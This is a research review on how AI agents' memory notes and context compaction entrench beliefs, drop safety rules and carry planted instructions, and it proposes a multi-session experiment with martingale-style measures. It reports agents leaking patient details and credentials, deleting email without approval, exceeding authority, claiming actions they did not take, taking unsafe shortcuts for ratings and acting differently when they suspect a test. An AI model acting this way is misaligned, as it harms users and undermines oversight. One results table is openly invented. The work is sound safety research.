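The two notes have the same length, firmness and level of detail. The behaviour they call for should also be equally far from what the agent does without a note, which is harder to arrange. If the agent already asks Dana 90% of the time, the harmless note can raise that rate by at most 10 percentage points, while the harmful note can lower it by 90. The harmful note would then seem more powerful only because it had more room to change behaviour. A researcher could avoid this by choosing tasks on which the agent asks about half the time without a note, then running both notes through the same sessions and rewrites.

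Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how readily harmless and harmful commitments persist. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tracks planted instructions from first exposure through storage to later decisions, and the same method would work for harmless ones. The closest matched design is in *The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026), which gave web-browsing agents short memories of the same length and structure, containing either good advice or plausible but wrong advice. On a set of 77 tasks, wrong advice shown at every step lowered the success rates of all five models, by up to 21 percentage points, while good advice brought only modest gains. But good advice helps only if it tells the agent something new, so the two kinds of advice weren't equally far from the agents' usual behaviour. The wrong advice also made agents fail tasks, which isn't the same as committing them to something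 harmful.

### Harmless notes with harmful effects

Researchers comparing harmless and harmful commitments have to sort notes by their effects, because many notes with harmful effects have content that looks harmless.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "temporal memory contamination" for cases in which records of ordinary past tasks cause unsafe behaviour on later, unrelated ones. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice stores notes about a diabetic patient's treatment and family history. When another diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant retrieves those notes and includes the first patient's private details in its reply.

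Counting such failures over time would be misleading because the tasks may also change. Even an agent without memory accumulated failures on a real mailbox from the energy company Enron, dating from before the company's collapse. The researchers therefore froze the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and tested the agent with each frozen copy on the same 40 requests. They counted a failure only if the agent behaved unsafely with its memory and safely without it, and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored record.

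The researchers tested eight memory designs. On two simulated office jobs of about 4,000 interactions each, designs that searched widely and kept records for a long time reached failure rates of about 30% to 50%, while a design that favoured recent records often stayed between 10% and 20%. Most of the rise in failures remained when the researchers shuffled the interactions, so the amount of stored content mattered more than its order. These rates overstate the danger in ordinary use because the researchers picked requests that had caused a failure in a pilot run. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates.

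A second experiment, on OpenClaw and a similar platform, is closer to the question of commitments. An agent wrote itself a note on how to do a routine job, such as checking that a service was running, and following the note could expose passwords or keys. The researchers kept that note the same and added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless developer records. None of the seven combinations of model and platform exposed credentials without the extra records, but with all 20,000 tokens added, they did so in 10% to 35% of 20 tasks, and no agent flagged the problem. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that safety instructions lose influence as memory grows, and that routine mentions of credentials make handling them seem normal. If so, an agent's caution could fade without any harmful note in the file.

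Screening notes for bad content wouldn't catch persistent harmless commitments. It can also miss notes derived from hostile text. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes summaries of toxic conversations that pass a toxicity check but still steer later agents towards toxic replies.

### Memories of users who were wrong or right

An accurate record of what a user believes can also mislead a model. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user held a mistaken view about science, medicine or morality. Three commercial memory products (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) extracted notes from the conversations, and a model then answered a related question. They measured how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context.

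On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched in 5.7% of cases when it could see the whole conversation. When it saw notes instead, it switched in 18.1% of cases using Zep, 34.3% using MemOS and 41.2% using Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where it switched in 1.1% of cases with the conversation and 2.6% to 3.7% with notes. Stored preferences also affected unrelated work. According to the ICLR 2026 abstract of *Recalling Too Well*, creative writing matched irrelevant preferences 87% to 91% of the time with memory products and 47% to 55% with the chat history.

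Zep, one of the vendors, objects in its reply, *Sycophancy is a design choice*, that the evaluation prompt told models to answer "solely" from their memories. When Bensal and colleagues presented the full conversation with the prompt they used for memories, the rate on moral questions rose from 12.6% to 21.4%. But extracted notes had higher rates than the conversation under either prompt, at 27.7% with a minimal prompt and 31.2% with the memory prompt, so the prompt explains only part of the difference.

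The researchers also tested cases in which the user was right, and concluded that "Memory systems correct as readily as they corrupt". This is the closest thing to direct evidence that memory's effect does not depend on its content. When a model had first answered wrongly and the notes recorded a correct belief, it switched to the right answer 72% to 87% of the time on moral questions and 38% to 43% of the time on science questions.

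The comparison is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Corruption rates cover questions the model first got right, while correction rates cover questions it first got wrong and may have been less sure about. Without context, GPT-5.2 missed only about 5% of the moral questions, or roughly ten of 200, so its correction rate there depends on very few cases. The full conversation also corrected 72% of wrong moral answers and 40% of wrong science answers, so little of the correction on science can be attributed to memory. The comparison also concerns a user's beliefs rather than the agent's own commitments.

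In *The Memory Trap*, notes about rigour made models reject sound work, so excessive caution can also become a standing rule. Self-feeding memory stores settled on true content in some cases and false content in others.

### Safety training and familiar rules

Safety training should make harmless commitments persist more readily than harmful ones, because it gives a model reasons to keep them that don't depend on a note. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this by giving each of seven models a rule, such as not to email anyone outside the company, and having them work until the software compacted the conversation into a summary. The models then received a request that broke the rule.

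No model broke a rule while the full rule was still in its context. After compaction into a summary, models broke the rules in 30% of runs. In a check on five of the models, the rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when the summary left it out.

Violations rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit of $100, but by only 6 points for norms that training already supports, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. This fits the finding that repeated rewriting tends to move notes towards a model's prior. A model may also follow a familiar rule even after losing the note.

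Memory can also weaken a model's trained resistance to openly harmful commitments. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent that had accumulated memories refused harmful requests 45% less, and the share of such requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

The compaction experiments took place within single tasks, but their results probably apply to notes. In a separate comparison, Chen found that violations rose by 45 points when the rule was a memory entry, by 50 when it was a user's instruction, and not at all when it was in the system message, which compaction does not change. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that read it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs after reading its own summaries and 53% after reading DeepSeek's.

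### Rules and tasks

A model that summarises its work for a later session has more reason to record what the task is than the limits on how to do it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. About 81% of the instructions survived compaction, but those about how to work and what not to do disappeared about six times as often as those about what to build.

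Agents can break a rule once a summary of their context omits it. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent cleaning up an inbox had to get approval before deleting email. It never deleted anything without approval in 100 sessions before compaction, but did so in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the rule. Restating the rule reduced the number only to 13. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents exceeded their authority in none of the runs when the summary kept their limits and in 87% when it left them out, which isolates the omission as the cause.

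A harmful plan could outlast a harmless promise because the plan describes a task ("move payments to the new vendor"), while the promise describes a limit on tasks ("ask the owner first"). If so, a harmful limit such as "don't mention failed payments to the owner" should be about as easily dropped as the promise to ask. None of these experiments included harmful limits, so they can't separate the effect of harmfulness from that of form. The refund notes about Dana would be a better test, since both are rules about how to work.

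### Promises to particular people

Agents don't always save their promises to memory. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, gave models follow-up requests such as "remember that I'm allergic to shellfish for next time". Four small open models with no tools made promises they couldn't keep, or claimed to have done something they hadn't, in 45.9% of their responses to these requests. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%. Every model also sometimes promised something its tools allowed but didn't call the tool. An agent that promises to ask before acting and doesn't save the promise will start the next session without it.

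Agents can also fail to keep promises that stay in the context. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an agent in a team chat promised someone that it would act once a condition was met, for example that it would book a room once the agenda was final. Depending on the model, the agent failed to act in 8% to 64% of runs in which nobody had cancelled the request. Some of these failures came from one kind of request that left out necessary text. When a colleague with no authority over the promise cancelled it, Qwen3.8-27B dropped it in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%.

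Smaller models made the opposite mistake, treating harmless commitments as too persistent rather than too weak. Qwen3.5-9B went ahead with the action in 69% of runs after the person who had asked for it cancelled it.

Keeping a written list of commitments stopped this second error in four of five models. Combined with a paragraph explaining who may cancel a promise, the list also raised GPT-6 Luna's accuracy from 49% to 83%. This suggests memory can stabilise promises when the agent records who made the request and whether it still stands. But each test took place in one continuous chat, and none included harmful promises. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), an agent playing a game abandoned its plan when researchers removed its external store of commitments, though they could measure this in only two runs.

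### Corrections by users

Users can undo a harmful note if they notice it. In tests by Bensal and colleagues, models with Mem0 adopted a user's moral mistake 42.1% of the time, but only 6.9% of the time when the user had admitted the mistake in the original conversation. When only the assistant objected, the rate barely fell, because Mem0's notes mostly recorded what the user had said. With Zep, whose notes kept more of what the assistant said, the rate was 24.8% when the assistant had agreed with the user and 15.7% when it had objected.

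But users also correct harmless behaviour. They notice every request for approval because it interrupts them, but they don't notice a skipped check until something breaks. The sweeping permission notes in *The Memory Trap* began when users told the agent to stop asking. User feedback could therefore remove a cautious habit faster than a risky one, although nobody has measured which kind it removes more often.

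### Rewards for shortcuts

Some agents save their most successful or highly rated runs as examples for later. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how this can turn a behaviour that worked under particular conditions into a general strategy. Suppose checking with the owner matters in one deployment out of 50. In the other 49, a session that skips the check finishes sooner with the same result. A memory that keeps the fastest successful runs will fill with examples of skipping the check, and none will show why it exists.

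Experiments support part of this account. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, several models with a memory of past successes and failures took unsafe shortcuts to get good ratings, and none did so without memory. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving skills. All 21 saved unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 caused harm in a new session. An agent could save a useful procedure together with its unsafe step after one successful run. Those tests included malicious tasks, so they don't show how often ordinary work produces such skills.

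Of the possible causes of asymmetry, this one gives the clearest reason to expect harmful habits to last longer, but it applies only to harm that saves effort or earns approval. A grudge against the vendor does neither. A harmless habit that visibly improves results, such as running the tests before each deployment, should also benefit from the same selection.

### Extra weight for bad events

People tend to remember insults longer than compliments, and a developer can build a similar bias into an agent's memory. *Generative Agents* (2023), an influential simulation of characters in a small town, ranks memories by how recent, important and relevant they are. This formula has no term for whether an event was good or bad. A course exercise in van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, adds one:

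score = R + L + I + V

where R is recency, L is relevance, I is importance and V is the emotional strength of the memory on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by 1.5 if the event was negative. Suppose the web-shop agent has two equally recent, relevant and important memories, "the vendor ignored us again" and "the vendor fixed the outage within an hour", each with a strength of 0.8. The complaint gets 1.2 extra points and the praise 0.8, so the complaint ranks higher whenever both match a search.

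The exercise has students compare agents with and without this term, but gives no results. The only related figures come from *PsychoAgent* (2026), a simulated family whose memory also weights emotion. In one illustrative run, the weight of one character's negative memories fell from about 0.88 to 0.52 after a prompt to reflect, while another's hardly changed. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) notes that none of the papers it reviews tests whether positive or negative states bias memory in language models. A bias could still enter the original formula through its importance score, since a model assigns that score and might rate conflicts highly.

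A memory of a bad event can also support a good commitment. If the agent once changed a payment setting without asking and the shop lost a day's sales, giving that memory extra weight would make the agent more likely to retrieve it and ask first in later sessions.

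## How to measure entrenchment across sessions

A test of entrenchment has to follow one tentative conclusion from the session where the agent forms it, through several sessions with no new evidence about it, to a session with evidence against it. *The Memory Trap* did part of this by comparing fresh sessions that had no memory, a transcript or the model's own note. In its test-repair experiment, the agent also updated its own note over ten sessions, but each session contained another example of the same fault. In the later sessions that measured the notes' effects, the agent had no tool for changing the notes. The results therefore don't show whether a note becomes firmer without new evidence. An experimenter could test this with the web-shop agent's suspicion of its payment vendor.

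### The sequence of sessions

Every session gets the same background page. According to this page, the vendor causes 20% of failed deployments, and two hangs followed by a success occur in 60% of the failures the vendor causes and 20% of the others. In session one, the agent sees this pattern in its log, so it should again put the probability that the vendor is at fault at 43%. The agent then writes its note.

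In sessions two to five, the agent does unrelated work, such as editing product descriptions. The software loads the notes at the start of each session, and the agent may rewrite them at the end. In session six, the agent receives the vendor's status page for the day of the failure, which shows no outage. According to the background page, the status page reports an outage 80% of the time when the vendor is at fault and 10% of the time when it isn't. The agent should now put the probability that the vendor was at fault at 14%. Sessions seven and eight are unrelated work again, to check whether the agent picks the suspicion back up from an old entry.

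Asking the agent for its opinion could change what it writes down. The experimenter can avoid this by copying each session, asking the copy how likely it is that the vendor caused the failure, and discarding the copy.

Some runs should keep the first note frozen to show how much the answers vary by chance. Each fresh session in these runs gets the same input, so average confidence can't grow across sessions. Any such growth must come through something the agent changed, such as a rewritten note, an added note or a payment setting.

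### The six arms

Before session five, the experimenter copies the memory store for each arm and edits only what that arm requires. The agent counts as holding the conclusion if it gives the vendor more than a 50% chance of being at fault. The results in the last column are invented.

| What session five reads | What the arm rules out | Runs that hold the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | The model would blame the vendor anyway | 10% |
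| An irrelevant note of equal length | Having any note makes the model more suspicious | 11% |
| The raw transcript of session one | The events alone explain the belief | 30% |
| The agent's own note, as rewritten | (the arm under test) | 62% |
| The same note, credited to another agent | The words alone explain the belief | 54% |
| The agent's own note with its hedge restored | Lost hedges explain the belief | 35% |

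With these numbers, most of the problem would come from wording. Restoring "may" and "not checked" lowers the rate by 27 percentage points, while attributing the note to another agent lowers it by 8. In the transcript arm, 30% of runs hold the conclusion after reading the log, even though the log warrants only 43% confidence in it. Those runs have gone beyond the evidence without a note.

In some first sessions, the agent won't write a note. *The Memory Trap* applied the no-memory rate to those runs to estimate how often an agent with a memory tool would go wrong. If the agent writes a note in 70% of sessions, the 62% in the table becomes 46% over all runs. An experimenter should report both figures, because models differ in how often they write notes. In *The Memory Trap*, Opus 4.7 wrote one after 70% of conversations about rigorous feedback, and three other models always did.

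### What to record

- Adoption: whether the agent holds the conclusion in session two, when it first reads the note.
- Stated confidence: the probability it gives in the discarded copy.
- Action: what it does when a new deployment fails, for example whether it opens the status page or routes payments around the vendor.
- Survival: whether it still holds the conclusion in sessions six to eight.
- Growth: how much its confidence changes between sessions two and five.

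Confidence and action need separate measures because a model's actions can differ from its stated intentions. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang et al., 2026) tested how five frontier models chose experiments from published datasets. The models' reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases, but they mostly chose candidates close to those already in their context. The web-shop agent might likewise write that it will consider other causes and then test only variations on the vendor explanation.

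Survival rates are easy to misread when they include only runs in which the agent adopted the conclusion. Suppose the agent adopts the conclusion in 60% of runs when the note is labelled as its own, and keeps it in 30% of those. When the note is labelled as another agent's, it adopts the conclusion in 40% of runs and keeps it in 45% of those. Under either label, the agent ends up holding the conclusion in 18% of all runs, even though the second label seems to make it more stubborn. It may have accepted notes with that label only when it was already inclined to agree.

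### The part due to self-authorship

The effect of labelling a note as the agent's own is

A = P(holds the conclusion | note labelled as its own) − P(holds the conclusion | same note labelled as another agent's)

In the invented results, A is 62% − 54%, or 8 percentage points. For the positions that Wang and Koch planted, the same subtraction gives 31 to 74 points in the three older models and 5 to 27 in the five newer ones.

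A positive value of A could mean that the model relies more on notes labeled as its own or less on notes labeled as another agent's. Adding an arm with no label would separate these explanations. A also measures only the effect of the label, because the model wrote the note in both arms. To test whether the model responds to its own style, the experimenter could have a different model write a note with the same claims and hedges, then test each note under both labels.

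### The martingale test

A sequence of beliefs is a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value:

E[bₖ₊₁ | everything known in session k] = bₖ

where bₖ is the probability the agent assigns to the conclusion in session k. If the agent expected to be more confident tomorrow, it would already have a reason to be more confident today.

For example, before opening the status page, an ideal agent whose belief is at 43% expects to see an outage with probability 40%. An outage would raise its belief to 86%, and a clean page would lower it to 14%. The average is 0.4 × 86% + 0.6 × 14%, or about 43%, so the agent expects no change on average even though the page will move its belief one way or the other. In sessions two to five, where no new evidence arrives, the belief shouldn't change. If it predictably strengthens, the conclusion is becoming entrenched.

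He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement. A judge model estimated the probability of an answer after each step of another model's reasoning. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the changes:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × belief before

The score is the slope, β₁. With a slope of 0.10, two questions that start at 30% and 70% end up 4 points further apart after one step. An ideal reasoner would have a slope of zero.

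He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, on opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and on whether a conference would accept a paper. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and system prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper acceptance and 0.103 for opinions. Telling models to question their first view barely lowered the average slope, from 0.075 with no system prompt to 0.072. In forecasting, predictions were less accurate in set-ups with slopes further from zero.

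These results come from single reasoning runs, without memory or outside evidence, by models from 2025 or earlier. The judge also gave its own assessment as an independent observer, so the scores may partly reflect how that assessment changed as it read. Two people who did the same task agreed fairly well with the judge (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but each rated only about 20 problems.

### Why the slope is not enough

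A slope can miss the kind of entrenchment that matters most for notes. Suppose four incidents leave the agent with different levels of suspicion, and a session then passes with no new evidence:

| Belief before | After, if beliefs spread apart | After, if every belief gains 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 30% |
| 40% | 38% | 50% |
| 60% | 62% | 70% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% |
| Average change | 0 points | +10 points |
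| Slope | 0.20 | 0 |

In the last column, every suspicion has grown stronger for no reason, but the slope is zero. Only the average change shows the increase.

Counting a note as fresh evidence at each reading gives an even more misleading result. In the running example, it takes the agent from 43% to 69%, 87% and 95%. The changes get smaller because probabilities can't exceed 100%, so a line fitted to them has a slope of about −0.40. That slope would count as overreaction to new data, though no data arrived. Converting probabilities to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) avoids the problem, because each rereading then adds the same amount, ln 3 or about 1.10. Average growth in log-odds over sessions two to five is therefore a better main measure than the slope.

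Confidence can also change early and then stop. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had two small open models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in context. In the example they plot, from Llama-3.1-8B, average beliefs drifted over about the first five answers and then levelled off. On one set of common-sense questions, this model's accuracy was 50% when the researchers pooled its repeated answers and 78% when it answered once in the usual way. The instruction to keep answering may have caused some of that loss, but a stable belief isn't necessarily accurate. An experimenter who measured only sessions five and later could miss growth that had already happened.

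### Testing beliefs when the right answer is unknown

In session six, the experimenter can compare the agent's belief with the warranted 14%. For a deployed agent, nobody knows how strong each piece of evidence is. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes a test, developed by Augenblick and Rabin, that works without this information. It compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. For a yes-or-no question, movement is the squared change in b, and uncertainty is b(1 − b). An ideal reasoner's expected movement equals its expected loss of uncertainty. For the status page, both are 0.122. If movement exceeds the loss of uncertainty on average across a set of beliefs, the agent is overreacting.

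An agent can pass both this test and the slope test while learning far too little from the page. For example, an agent that went from 43% to only 52% after an outage, and to only 37% after a clean page, would still average 43%.

Noisy measurements cause another problem, which Akke and colleagues worked out. If one reading of the agent's belief happens to be too high, the next will probably be lower, so the belief seems to fall back. With independent errors, a perfectly rational agent gets an average slope of

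−σ² / (V + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the measurement error and V is the variance of the true beliefs. If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and readings have an error of 10, the slope is −100/500, or −0.20. A real slope of 0.25 would come out as exactly zero.

Their correction estimates the slope using an earlier reading, taken one step before the change begins. The error in that reading doesn't affect either of the two readings used to compute the change. For a simulated rational agent, the uncorrected slope was −0.035 and the corrected slope was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. This kind of noise lowers slopes, so it can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found.

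Even after correction, the models that Akke and colleagues tested overreacted to new results, and their beliefs moved most after the first batch. He and colleagues measured entrenchment in models that received no outside evidence as they reasoned, so the two findings don't conflict. The same agent could grow more confident through sessions two to five and then give too much weight to the status page in session six. Pooling all the sessions could make these two errors cancel out.

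### Information in the notes, planted text and suspicion of a test

A session that has only the note may be right to trust it. "May be unreliable" could stand for stronger or weaker evidence than the log contained, so the note doesn't justify any exact belief. One solution, used in *Lessons from Luck*, is to supply the evidence along with the note. Here, that means running every arm a second time with the log attached. The runs without the log are still needed to show how deployed agents behave, since they often don't have it. Lost information can also hide entrenchment. If a rewrite drops the reason for the suspicion, the agent may drift back towards 20% through forgetting, which can be mistaken for open-mindedness.

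Planted notes are easier to control than real ones, but a model may respond differently to text it didn't write. Khullar and colleagues found that models judged their own code leniently, but this leniency largely disappeared when the code came from another model. Real notes might therefore have an effect even if planted ones don't. The experimenter should collect many notes that the agent wrote in session one and use each one in every arm. The edited arms will still contain some text the agent didn't write, so the edits should be as small as possible.

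The setup could also look like a test, for example if a memory file contains one dubious sentence and a status page then contradicts it. A model that infers it is being tested might check more carefully than usual. Placing the dubious sentence among ordinary entries and varying when the contrary evidence arrives would help. The experimenter can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and see whether the results change when those runs are excluded. This search will miss runs in which the model recognizes the test but doesn't mention it.

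### Averages that describe no run

Suppose every run starts at 50% confidence, and after four sessions without evidence half are at 90% and half at 10%. The runs pass the martingale test because their average confidence hasn't changed. They also pass the comparison of movement with uncertainty, because each has moved by 0.16 and lost 0.16 of uncertainty. But every run has become much more certain without learning anything, so in sessions without evidence the experimenter should check whether beliefs moved more than in the frozen runs, as well as whether they moved in one direction.

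When agents read their own earlier memory entries, their runs can split into two groups, which the average alone would not show. In one set of 20 runs by Chen and colleagues, the memory stores ended with an average of 46% false records, but no store ended between 31% and 51%. Plotting every run's final belief would make such a split easy to see.

### Runs that share an incident

Chen and colleagues ran five models on each seed, a number that sets a program's random choices. In their experiment, the seed also picked the invented company and its false figure, so all five models faced the same question and tended to end up the same way. When m runs share a seed, the design effect is

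1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how similar the outcomes of those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs they are worth. With five models and ρ of 0.69, the design effect was about 3.75, so 45 runs carried as much information as 12.

In the vendor experiment, the incident corresponds to the seed. Forty incidents with five models each would make 200 runs, but if ρ were also 0.69, they would give only as much information as about 53 independent runs. If half of the runs held the conclusion, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, rather than the 7 expected from 200 independent runs. Doubling the number of incidents would raise the effective number of runs to about 107, while doubling the number of models would raise it only to 55. Several sessions from one run aren't independent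 either, so the incident should remain the unit of analysis however many sessions the experimenter measures.

Comparisons between arms are much less affected, because taking the difference within the same incident cancels whatever makes that incident easy or hard. In data from 44 seeds, Chen and colleagues found design effects of 1.14 to 1.47 for such differences, compared with about 3.6 for simple rates. The self-authorship measure A is a difference of this kind, so 200 pairs of runs might be equivalent to 136 to 175 independent pairs.

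A small pilot can't show how large the problem is. In one condition tested by Chen and colleagues, the seed seemed to account for 2% of the variation with three seeds and 69% with nine. They calculate that an experimenter would need 24 seeds per model for an 80% chance of detecting a 40-point difference between two models, and 98 per model for a 20-point difference.
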